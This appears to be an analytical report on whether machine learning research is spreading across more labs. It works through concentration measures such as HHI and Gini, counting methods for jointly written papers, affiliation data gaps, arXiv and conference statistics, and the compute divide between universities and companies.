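# Whether machine learning research is becoming more distributed across labs: the evidence from papers and model releases

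## Who does machine learning research, and how its spread is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting to examples instead of following hand-written rules. Research in the field produces papers, which describe methods and findings, and models, which are the trained programs themselves, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Universities, companies and public institutes produce both, but in very different proportions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, finds that universities still write most of the papers, while companies build almost all the notable models. Notable models are those that the research group Epoch AI lists in its register for their technical advance, influence, use or cost.

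People ask whether machine learning research is becoming more distributed because the answer affects oversight. If a few firms do most of the work, outsiders have a harder time checking it, but regulators have fewer parties to deal with. The published figures conflict, in good part because analysts count different things and count them in different ways.

### The organisations

In this report, an actor is any organisation that produces machine learning research. Universities are the most numerous. Large firms such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba run research labs alongside their other businesses and can use their own data centres. Startups are younger companies, and some grow quickly. Anthropic emerged in 2021, and *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) estimates that the training run for its model Claude 2 was the third-largest up to mid-2023. Nonprofits such as the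 Allen Institute for AI publish papers and release models without selling a product, and government institutes such as France's CNRS do publicly funded research.

Studies define these types differently. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the weaknesses that language researchers acknowledge in their own papers, uses two main classes: companies on the Forbes Global 2000 list, with their labs and subsidiaries, and everyone else (universities, government labs, nonprofits and small startups). This division may suit a study of large companies, but it can't show whether startups are gaining on universities, because both are in the same class. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sort papers into academic, industry, mixed and unknown. When the listed affiliations are unclear, they use authors' email addresses. They count government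 addresses as academic and some .org addresses as unknown, although nonprofits usually use .org.

Counting model downloads includes contributors who fit none of the usual types. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face, the main website for downloading models, and needed separate categories for volunteer communities and for individual users with no stated employer. A count restricted to formal organisations leaves these contributors out, although some of the individuals attract more downloads than well-known companies do.

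### What it takes to train a model

A researcher can write a machine learning paper with a laptop and a good idea, but training a large model is closer to an industrial job. A language model, which produces text, starts as a very long list of random numbers called parameters or weights. Developers feed it text, and at each point it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this trillions of times produces a model that can write.

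Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers state in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six arises because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter. In its documentation, Epoch AI works through the example of Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A second estimate uses the hardware. Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours, equivalent to a thousand specialised chips running for 72 days. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed of some 312 trillion operations a second, and assuming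 that the chips achieved 40% of it, gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two independent estimates agree fairly well, differing by about 9%.

The definition covers only the training of the finished model. It excludes failed runs and trial experiments, so the figure understates the compute a lab needs to produce the model. When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its data, Epoch AI sometimes has to infer the compute from the model's scores on standard tests, which is much less reliable than either method above.

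Most people who build on large models take a base model, which somebody else trained from scratch, and make a derivative from it. Fine-tuning briefly continues the training on a smaller set of examples to suit the model to a task or style. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Either costs a small fraction of the original training, so a register that lists every derivative will show far more "model developers" than one that lists only base models.

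### Three kinds of access

Whether others can build on a model depends on whether and how its developer releases it. With API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and customers send it text over the internet, usually for a fee, and receive the output. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machines. The public cannot use an unreleased model at all. Epoch AI also has a separate class for models that people can use through a website or app but not through an API, and it splits open-weight models by licence, since some developers forbid commercial use or attach other conditions.

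Researchers can do much more with a model when its weights are available. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, examined how scientists use models. Prompting, where the researcher supplies inputs and studies the outputs, works on both open and closed models. Customised fine-tuning and close examination of a model's internals mostly require the weights, because APIs offer little of either. An outside lab with only API access can therefore test a leading model's behaviour but can do little to study how it works internally.

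Developers can call a model "open-weight" without releasing its training data or code. Longpre and colleagues follow the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of "open source", in reserving that term for models whose developers also describe the data in enough detail. Not everyone who may download a model can use it, which *Beyond Release* (2025) describes as the difference between availability and accessibility. For example, Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter. The chips that Meta trained it on hold 80 gigabytes each, so a research group needs two of them just to load the model at that precision.

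### Four questions inside one

"More distributed" can mean at least four things:

1. Are there more actors?
2. Are their shares of the output more equal?
3. Are the followers closer to the leaders in what they can do?
4. Do new actors depend on a few suppliers of base models or chips?

Research can become more distributed by one measure but not by others. If two hundred universities started machine learning groups that each published three papers a year, while the largest companies doubled their already huge output, more organizations would be doing research, but the inequality among them might well increase too.

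Counts of papers or models reveal little about how close other labs are to the leaders in ability. A field with only two labs, evenly matched, would have almost no gap but very few actors. Cottier and colleagues used training compute to track closeness. They found that Google's labs led for much of the 2010s, that OpenAI, founded in 2015, caught up quickly and then held the record with GPT-4, and that Meta stayed behind the frontier throughout, by an estimated factor of at least six. The leader changed, but the frontier was still limited to very few firms. Other researchers measure the gap as a lag, the number of months between a leader's model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model matching it.

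Dependence is the easiest of the four to overlook. If ten groups each adapt the same company's base model and their derivatives draw equal numbers of downloads, crediting the groups gives the field ten equal actors, while crediting the company gives it one. Longpre and colleagues regard both methods as valid and use the second, which they call recursive model attribution, for some of their analyses. The first method measures who takes part. The second measures whose decisions affect the other participants, since all ten groups would be affected if the company stopped releasing weights. Labs that are otherwise independent can also depend on the same chip supplier. According to Stanford HAI, a single manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

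### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors account for most of an output. Economists developed standard measures of it for markets, and these work just as well for papers, models or downloads. All of them start from each actor's share of the total. If actor i produces xᵢ papers out of a total of X, its share is sᵢ = xᵢ / X.

The top-k share adds up the shares of the k largest actors:

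Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ, with actors ranked from the largest down

It is easy to grasp, but the choice of k is arbitrary and everything below the cut-off drops out of sight. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share, and squares each one so that large actors weigh more than in proportion:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With one actor the HHI is 1; with a great many small ones it comes close to 0. Its inverse is easier to picture:

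Effective number of actors = 1 / HHI

This is the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same HHI. Ten equal firms have an HHI of 0.10 and an effective number of ten. The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, compares every actor with every other:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs, each pair counted in both directions) / (2 × n² × mean output)

It is 0 when all actors produce the same amount and approaches 1 when one actor among many produces everything.

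A hypothetical case shows how much the results can differ. Four labs publish 40, 30, 20 and 10 papers in a year. Some years later, those four publish the same numbers of papers and six new labs publish 2 each, bringing the total from 100 to 112.

| Measure | Four labs | Ten labs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 4 | 10 | more spread |
| Top-four share | 100% | 89% | more spread |
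| HHI | 0.30 | 0.24 | more spread |
| Effective number of actors | 3.3 | 4.1 | more spread |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.58 | less equal |

The HHI at the start is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. The differences between the four labs add up to 200, counting each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 200 / (2 × 4² × 25) = 0.25. After the newcomers arrive, the differences add up to 1,304, and the Gini coefficient rises to 1,304 / (2 × 10² × 11.2) = 0.58.

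Both results are correct, and rewriting the HHI shows why they differ. It equals (1 + V) / n, where n is the number of actors and V, a measure of inequality, is the variance of their output divided by the square of the mean. In the example, V rises from 0.20 to 1.41, so the labs have become much less equal. But n also rises, from 4 to 10, which is enough to lower the HHI from 1.20 / 4 = 0.30 to 2.41 / 10 = 0.24. The Gini coefficient reflects the greater inequality but isn't lowered by the increase in the number of labs. Longpre and colleagues, who use both measures, describe the HHI as emphasising market leaders and the Gini coefficient as treating all participants alike. The effective number of labs in the table rises by less than one, even though six labs were added.

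The Gini coefficient also depends on which labs the analyst lists. Suppose the six small labs had existed from the beginning but had published nothing. An analyst who included them with zero papers would report a fall from 0.70 to 0.58, while one who worked only from lists of published papers would report a rise from 0.25 to 0.58. The zeros make no difference to the HHI. Since databases of papers contain only institutions with at least one paper, the arrival of many small labs will tend to raise the Gini coefficient, so a rise is weak evidence that any lab has been forced out.

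None of these measures tracks which labs are at the top, so the top-four share can stay at 89% for a decade even if all four labs are replaced. A falling share also does not imply falling output, since the original labs in the example lost 11 percentage points without publishing fewer papers.

Competition authorities square whole percentages, so the HHI often appears on a scale from 0 to 10,000. Dividing by 10,000 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market, whose HHI is 2,600, or 0.26. According to the page, the authorities generally consider markets above 1,800 highly concentrated and those from 1,000 to 1,800 moderately concentrated. By that standard, the invented field is highly concentrated both before and after. But officials chose these thresholds for judging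 company mergers, and there is no particular reason to treat 0.18 as a danger point for scientific papers.

### Who gets credit for a joint paper

Every share rests on a decision about how to credit work that several institutions did together. Take a real paper that Maganur and Kejriwal use as an illustration, on socially responsible AI algorithms. It has three authors, two at Arizona State University and one at IBM. Egghe and Rousseau (2025), in *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting*, set out four classical ways of scoring such a paper, which give these results:

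| Rule | Arizona State | IBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One credit per author | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, split by institution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fractional, split by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Whole counting gives every institution on a paper a full credit, so the credits add up to more than the number of papers. Fractional counting splits one credit per paper, either equally among institutions or in proportion to their number of authors, and analysts do not always make clear which method they used.

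The choice between whole and fractional counting can alter a trend over several years, because joint work grows. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers a year with five authors each. At first, one of the five is a company researcher on 10 of the papers, and later on 50. Under whole counting, the company's share of all credits rises from 9% to 33%. Under fractional counting by author, it rises from 2% to 10%. The company has become more involved, but a reader who sees only the whole-counting figures might suppose that it now does a third of the research.

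Neither whole nor fractional counting is simply correct. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes the argument that they measure different things, with whole counting measuring participation and fractional counting measuring contribution. A common objection to fractional counting is that co-authors seldom contribute equally. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) accepts this but responds that whole counting also gives co-authors equal weight, and favours anyone who collaborates a lot. Neither method accounts for who led the work, so giving a university and a company equal credit for a joint paper hides which side led it. In AI the first author usually writes the paper, and *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of papers from leading conferences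 since 2010, found that about 80% of joint university and company papers since 2012 have had a university first author.

The effect of choosing full or fractional credit depends on the data. Cottier and colleagues gave full credit to every company on a paper, which did little harm because only 3.6% of the papers in their set involved more than one of the companies they compared. The effect can be bigger between countries. For a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, Stanford HAI would credit each country with one publication. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, uses fractional data, in which the United States receives four sixths of the paper and the other two countries a sixth each. National shares from the two sources are therefore not comparable, though both draw on OpenAlex,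 an open catalogue of scholarly papers.

### Mergers, joint posts and missing affiliations

A trend can also change when the research has not, most obviously after a merger. The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* starts with ten equal firms and merges two of them, which raises the HHI from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers the effective number from 10 to 8.3. A merger between actors with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, so a merger between large actors raises it far more than one between small actors. Suppose the largest lab in the invented case, with its 40 papers, took over the one with 10, and every researcher kept writing the same papers. The HHI of the ten-lab field would rise from 0.24 to 0.305, slightly above its level before the six newcomers arrived.

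The merger that most affects data on machine learning research took place in 2023, when Google combined its Google Brain lab with DeepMind, a London company that its parent already owned. Analysts classify these labs differently. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models under Google. Cottier and colleagues kept DeepMind separate because it had long operated with considerable independence. Epoch AI lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as different organisations. Each choice is defensible, but a series that treats the labs as separate up to 2023 and as one afterwards will show a jump in concentration that reflects the merger more than a change in the research. Using one definition for the whole period avoids this, but misdescribes the ownership in some years.

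Many researchers hold a university post and a company job at once, which makes it hard to classify their work as academic or industrial. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies' presence in language research, annotators marked such people as "DUAL" and left the decision about them to a later stage. Hung points out that fractional counting does not solve this problem, because the credit then depends on how the database recorded the person. If more professors take company posts, this will look like research moving out of universities only when analysts assign those professors to their companies.

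Thresholds have a similar effect. Maganur and Kejriwal call a paper mixed if it has at least one academic and one industry affiliation. For models, Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which uses Epoch AI's register, counts a project as a collaboration only when academia and industry each supply at least 30% of the authors. The paper by two Arizona State authors and one from IBM would pass both tests. With one more university author, IBM's share would drop to 25%, and the paper would still count as mixed but not as a collaboration. As author lists grow longer, the 30% rule will tend to classify fewer projects as joint even if companies contribute as many authors as before.

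Missing affiliations distort measured shares most when they are more common for one group than for another. Suppose universities publish 800 papers a year and companies 200, and a database at first identifies the affiliation of 90% of each. Company papers then make up 20% of the identified total, which is the correct share. Later, companies put more of their work on their own websites, and the database identifies only half of it. The apparent company share falls to 12%, and a reader would conclude that industry was withdrawing. If the gaps had grown equally for both groups, the totals would have fallen but the shares would have stayed the same. This is a real risk because OpenAlex, according to Hung, has affiliations for only about half of its AI publications. Maganur and Kejriwal tried to correct for missing affiliations by checking 50 unidentified papers from each year by hand and reassigning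 the rest in the same proportions. The correction raised the growth in industry-only papers between 2023 and 2024 from 56% to 105%, but this very large revision depends on a handful of papers in two small samples.

Wrong affiliations can be worse than missing ones, because nothing flags them. In the Arizona State and IBM example, the automated process recorded "Computer Science Engineering", evidently a department, as a separate institution. If credit were split by institution, IBM's share would fall from a half to a third. Such errors affect small organisations most. Cottier and colleagues found 236 works in OpenAlex whose raw affiliation text mentioned OpenAI, but searching by the database's own institution label returned only 81. The database did not link OpenAI to the paper that introduced GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT. It did credit OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of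 the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The original paper had no company affiliation, but one of its authors had joined OpenAI by the time of the reprint. The reprint had more than 18,000 citations, among the most in the collection, and the team removed it by hand.

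## What counts of papers and citations show

Stanford HAI counts AI papers worldwide by applying an automatic classifier to the titles and abstracts of English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex. By this count, researchers published about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, the latest year available. The number grew only 6.3% from 2023 to 2024. Nearly half of the 2024 papers appeared in journals and about a quarter at conferences, although machine learning researchers present much of their best-known work at conferences. The total therefore includes much research with little connection to the leading labs.

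Among the 2024 papers with a known affiliation, universities produced 68.1%, government institutes 12.4%, companies 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. The company share was higher in the United States (24.6%) and in China (18%), where government institutes produced another 25.1%. Europe had the highest university share of the three, at 55.3%. The university share in all three is well below the world figure, so papers from everywhere else must come almost entirely from universities. The world university share can therefore rise because universities in India or Brazil publish more, even if nothing changes in the countries that host the leading labs.

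The shares by country depend heavily on missing data. OpenAlex had no country for 39.3% of the 2024 papers, more than twice China's share. Leaving those papers out gives very different percentages:

| Region | Share of all AI papers, 2024 | Share of those with a known country |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18% |
| India | 7.6% | 12% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12% |
| Rest of the world | 17.1% | 28% |
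| Unknown | 39.3% | |

The second column is accurate only if the papers whose country is unknown resemble the rest, which nobody has established. In 2024 the share of such papers jumped, probably because of changes in the database, and the American share of all papers fell by three percentage points. Some of that fall may be an artefact, since a growing unknown category tends to lower every country's share. The American share of citations fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%.

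### The hundred most-cited papers

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. It attributes 17 of them to companies in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024, while universities produced the most in every year. Companies still contribute substantially to the most influential research, however. Google had seven papers in the 2024 list, level with Stanford University, and Microsoft had five, level with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

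Google alone had more papers than the whole company category. This is possible because Stanford HAI puts joint work by companies and universities in a separate category, so the drop from 17 to six is only in papers that companies wrote without a university. Companies may be working with universities more often, or they may be publishing less of their best work, and the list doesn't show which.

The list of top papers has become more evenly spread across countries under whole counting. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of top papers with an American author fell from 64 to 46, while the number with a Chinese author rose from 33 to 41 and the number with an Australian author rose from 6 to 14.

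The 2024 list can also change as citations accumulate, as Stanford HAI warns. Papers from that year have had little time to gather citations, and early citations favour work that many people can use immediately. The list includes only 100 papers a year, out of some 258,000, so a few papers that gain citations late could noticeably alter the company total.

### Universities and companies on arXiv

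More recent figures come from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Maganur and Kejriwal collected about 127,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 in its artificial intelligence category, cs.AI. They looked up each paper's institutions in the OpenAlex database and used the paper's web version when OpenAlex had no record. They gave the names and affiliations to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, which sorted the institutions and labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown.

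Using email addresses in unclear cases raised the model's accuracy from 87% to 93% on 100 papers that the researchers checked by hand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94%, but running it on the whole collection would have cost far more.

| Year | Academic only | Industry only | Mixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 |
| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 |
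| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 |

Every category grew enormously, but the balance between them hardly moved. The next table gives shares of the classified papers, and then shares of all papers after Maganur and Kejriwal had reassigned the unknown ones using their hand-checked samples:

| Type of paper | Classified, 2021 | Classified, 2025 | Corrected, 2021 | Corrected, 2025 |
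|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 62% | 65% | 64% | 64% |
| Industry only | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Mixed | 30% | 26% | 27% | 28% |

Without the correction, the university share seems to rise slightly and the share of joint work to decline, but both changes disappear once the correction is applied. The correction is rough because it relies on 50 hand-checked papers a year, which gives a percentage from each sample a margin of error of about 13 points. Since unknown papers made up more than a third of the 2025 total, that error leaves an uncertainty of about five points in the corrected academic share. The corrected share rises to 68% in 2023 and falls to 65% in 2024, but this may be due to chance in the samples, since 41 of the 50 papers checked for 2023 were academic, compared with 33 of the 50 for 2024.

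The classifier also introduces error. If it mislabels about 7% of papers, it makes nearly as many mistakes as there are industry-only papers, so a change of one or two percentage points in the industry-only share means very little. The data do show that output grew to 3.6 times its 2021 level without either universities or companies clearly displacing the other.

The balance between academia and industry had been less steady in the preceding years. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched the affiliations on 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share of purely academic papers fell by about 2.9 percentage points a year, and the share with both academic and industry affiliations rose by 3.6. The industry-only share stayed flat, so companies were becoming more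 involved mainly by writing papers with universities.

These figures aren't fully comparable with the arXiv series, because conferences select papers and arXiv mostly does not. Hagendorff and Meding also identified companies from a fixed list of 34 names, which includes Google and Microsoft but omits OpenAI, so a paper by OpenAI and a university would have counted as academic. Still, a few omissions are unlikely to explain such a large rise in joint papers, which seems to have levelled off by the early 2020s.

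### Joint papers compared with chance

Longer author lists produce more joint papers even if researchers' habits stay the same. The average cs.AI paper had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025, and each extra author is another chance of including someone from the other sector. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore compare the observed share of mixed papers with the share that would arise if every paper drew its authors at random. If a proportion a of all authors work in academia and a proportion c in companies, the probability that a paper with k authors includes both is:

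P(k) = 1 − [(1 − a)ᵏ + (1 − c)ᵏ − (1 − a − c)ᵏ]

The first term in the brackets is the probability that no author is academic, and the second that none works for a company. The third removes the double counting of papers with neither. Averaging P(k) over all the papers in a month gives the expected mixed share, and the Normalized Collaboration Index (NCI) is:

NCI = observed mixed share / expected mixed share

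An index of 1 means that academics and company researchers write together as often as chance would predict. Leaving out authors with unknown affiliations, the yearly counts and team sizes imply that about 72% of authors are academic and 28% work in companies. If co-authors were matched by chance, a five-author paper would be mixed, meaning it had authors from both groups, with a probability of 1 − 0.28⁵ − 0.72⁵, or about 0.80. If a fifth of five-author papers are mixed, the index is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

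Maganur and Kejriwal found monthly index values of roughly 0.23 to 0.37, or 0.33 to 0.47 after they reassigned the unknown papers. They conclude that something suppresses collaboration between universities and companies, and suggest the cost of computing as a likely cause. But random mixing, which would give an index of 1, is a very demanding standard, because researchers mostly write with nearby colleagues and their own students. An index well below 1 would be normal even if nothing discouraged universities and companies from working together.

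The expected share also depends on the assumption that half the authors on every mixed paper work for companies. If the true figure were a fifth, company researchers would make up about 18% of all authors, the expected share for a five-author paper would fall to 0.63, and the index in the example would rise from 0.25 to 0.32, still far below 1. The index's trend is more useful than its level, and it is flat for machine learning and computational linguistics. Only human-computer interaction, which had the lowest median of the three subfields tested, shows a modest rise. The two sectors are therefore not obviously merging or separating.

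### Institutions at the leading conferences

Shares by sector can stay constant while a few universities pull ahead of the rest, so measuring concentration requires counts for individual institutions. The most selective venues for machine learning papers are conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to its fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 of 19,525, compared with 3,704 of 11,603 the year before.

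Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* gives totals by affiliation. These must be authorships (one for each author on each paper), since China's total of 12,046 is more than double the number of accepted papers. BestHub's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* counts papers. BestHub is a secondary source, but its figure for Tsinghua University is within one paper of the 332 that Ling's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reported from a separate analysis by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy.

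| Institution | NeurIPS 2025, authorships | ICLR 2026, papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 859 | 331 |
| Peking University | 607 | 231 |
| Google | 550 | outside the top five |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 517 | 240 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 464 | 206 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 461 | outside the top five |
| Zhejiang University | 456 | 220 |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | 439 | outside the top five |

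Even the largest institutions have small shares of NeurIPS authorships. The eight leading countries account for 26,167 authorships. Tsinghua's 859 are about 3% of this total, and all eight institutions in the table together reach 17%. Even if every other institution were as large as the eighth, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the HHI would be under 0.018, equivalent to at least 56 institutions of equal size. The effective number is probably much higher, because most institutions are far smaller than that. The calculation assumes that Paper Copilot's tallies by institution and by country cover the same authors.

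The result for ICLR is similar, and it again depends heavily on the counting method. BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* lists regional totals that add up to about 12,600 papers, although the conference accepted only 5,357, probably because it uses whole counting. Tsinghua researchers therefore took part in about 6% of the accepted papers but hold less than 3% of the credits.

The ranking changes among the papers that organisers choose for oral presentation, about 4% of the total. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) finds that Chinese institutions account for about 40% of affiliations on posters, the standard format, but 30% on oral papers, while American institutions account for about 30% on posters and 40% on oral papers. Companies are also more prominent among oral papers. Microsoft had 15 and Meta 14, more than any American university, though Tsinghua led with 19. Counting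 all accepted papers therefore tends to understate companies' share of the work that conference organisers value most.

A single year can't show whether the field is becoming more or less concentrated, and nobody seems to have published an HHI or Gini series for institutions at NeurIPS or ICLR over several years. The nearest substitute is *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), a study of language models as peer reviewers, which credits each paper to its first author's institution. Ten institutions produced 27.0% of the papers that human reviewers placed in the higher tiers of ICLR 2023, and 26.7% in 2024. The share barely changed, but the data cover only two years of one conference.

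*From Replication to Redesign* mainly studies a ranking system built on OpenAI's GPT models, which favoured established institutions much more strongly. Ten institutions supplied 43.8% of the system's top choices for 2023 and 37.2% for 2024. If conferences used systems like this for more of their reviewing, their accepted papers could become more concentrated without any change in who does the research.

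Gini coefficients exist for one small branch of the field, research on bias in AI systems. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined 692 papers and calculated a coefficient of 0.59 across the 703 institutions of all authors. For first authors alone, it was 0.39 across 369 institutions. They concluded that leadership of this research is more widely spread than participation in it.

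But the second coefficient leaves out the 334 institutions that had no first author. Including them as zeros gives 334/703 + (369/703) × 0.39, or about 0.68. Over the same 703 institutions, first authorship is therefore more unequal than participation, the reverse of the published conclusion. The individual shares do support part of what Shrestha and colleagues say about companies. In general work on fairness, Google's share falls from 18.6% when they count all authors to 9.6% when they count first authors, while Carnegie Mellon University's rises from 11.1% to 15.8%.

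### More researchers, narrower subjects

If a thousand universities all worked on variations of the same language model, research would be spread across many labs but concentrated on a few ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured the spread of ideas across 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, giving extra weight to words that are frequent in that abstract but rare elsewhere. For each year, they counted the papers with each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of those counts, which is higher when more papers share the same few keywords.

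The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for almost three decades, then rose to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. The rise began in the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Citations also became more unequal. Their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly. Using five or 15 keywords per abstract instead of ten gives the same break in 2017.

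A growing field also brings in many rare words, which can raise the coefficient just as small new labs do. But computer science grew for decades before 2017 without raising the coefficient, so growth alone is a poor explanation for such a sudden turn.

A better explanation may be that computer scientists moved into AI. Lu and colleagues estimate that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. Stanford HAI, using a different classifier, puts the share at 40.9% in 2024. Lu and colleagues also found that 54% of about 919,000 changes in authors' main subfield from one active year to the next were moves into AI. This migration would bring more people and institutions into machine learning while making computer science as a whole less varied.

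It is less certain whether machine learning itself has narrowed. Lu and colleagues treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea, and considered it established once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. The number of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, then gradually fell each time. But AI kept producing more new ideas and losing fewer old ones than the rest of computer science, and the gap grew with each wave. By this measure, variety has declined most clearly outside AI.

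Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough uses up some of the variety of ideas that the next one could come from, and that the stock of active ideas has begun to shrink since ChatGPT. They acknowledge that this last period is too short for a firm conclusion. It is also the hardest to measure. Their copy of OpenAlex dates from December 2025, so it was probably missing papers from the final months, and no word that first appeared in 2025 could yet have appeared in a second year. Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas, because two different methods can share a vocabulary and an old method can get a new name.

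Conference rules might narrow the field further. Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, and gave each reviewer a preference for work like their own. Accepted papers clustered more around the tastes of the prolific five as the rule became stronger. Lu and colleagues note that the simulation shows only that this effect is possible, but it illustrates how a few actors could gain influence over a field's direction while their share of its papers stayed small.

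### Quality, AI-written papers and coverage

Counting papers gives a minor variation on an existing method the same weight as the Transformer. Limiting the count to leading conferences only partly corrects this, because peer review is a noisy filter. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and measured how far the later papers building on each submission depart from the earlier work it drew on. Reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with this measure, and accepted papers did no better on average than rejected ones.

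The measure uses only citations among ICLR submissions, and covers 62% of them, so it misses influence elsewhere. Huang also cites an experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same 166 submissions and reached different decisions on about 26%. The number of papers a lab has accepted in a single year therefore depends a fair amount on luck, especially for labs with only a few submissions.

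Language models have made papers easier to write. Maganur and Kejriwal refer to estimates, which predate the current generation of models, that authors used them in preparing more than 10% of recent papers in some venues. When a paper takes less work, a rise in the number of papers overstates the rise in research. Language models could also change each lab's share of papers. Small groups with few native English speakers might gain the most from help with writing, or large labs that can run many automated experiments might gain more. Affiliation data alone can't separate these effects from a real change in who does research.

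Affiliations also do not show who funded a paper. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers in Hagendorff and Meding's collection acknowledged funding or other help from a company. Joint posts make the figures even harder to interpret, and *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) found a growing number of them at NeurIPS.

The share of papers with a recorded institution varies greatly between conferences. The database in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) has institutions for about 74% of papers from NeurIPS and ICLR and 70% from ICML, but only 35% from ACL, the main conference on language processing, and 17% from ICRA, a large robotics conference. A ranking of institutions that pooled all five would give too little weight to labs that specialise in language or robotics. If a company stops publishing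 altogether, its new work never enters the database and so isn't counted as missing.

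## Whether computing costs push universities out

Paper counts show a fairly steady balance between universities and companies since 2021, but they don't show whether university researchers are writing the papers they would have chosen to write. Many people in the field believe the price of computing has pushed universities out of the most important work. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of parameters, tends to give better results with more computing power. Large technology companies can afford the chips and the engineers who keep large clusters of them running, so their share of the research should have grown as deep learning took over the field.

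*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) named this gap in resources the compute divide. In its model, an organisation's output of papers depends on its knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort, and organisations without equipment fall behind when equipment starts to matter more. But an organisation can also borrow what it lacks, as when a university uses the machines of a firm it works with. A publishable paper may also need far less equipment than a leading machine learning model. The claim that costly computing reduces universities' share of research therefore needs separate evidence.

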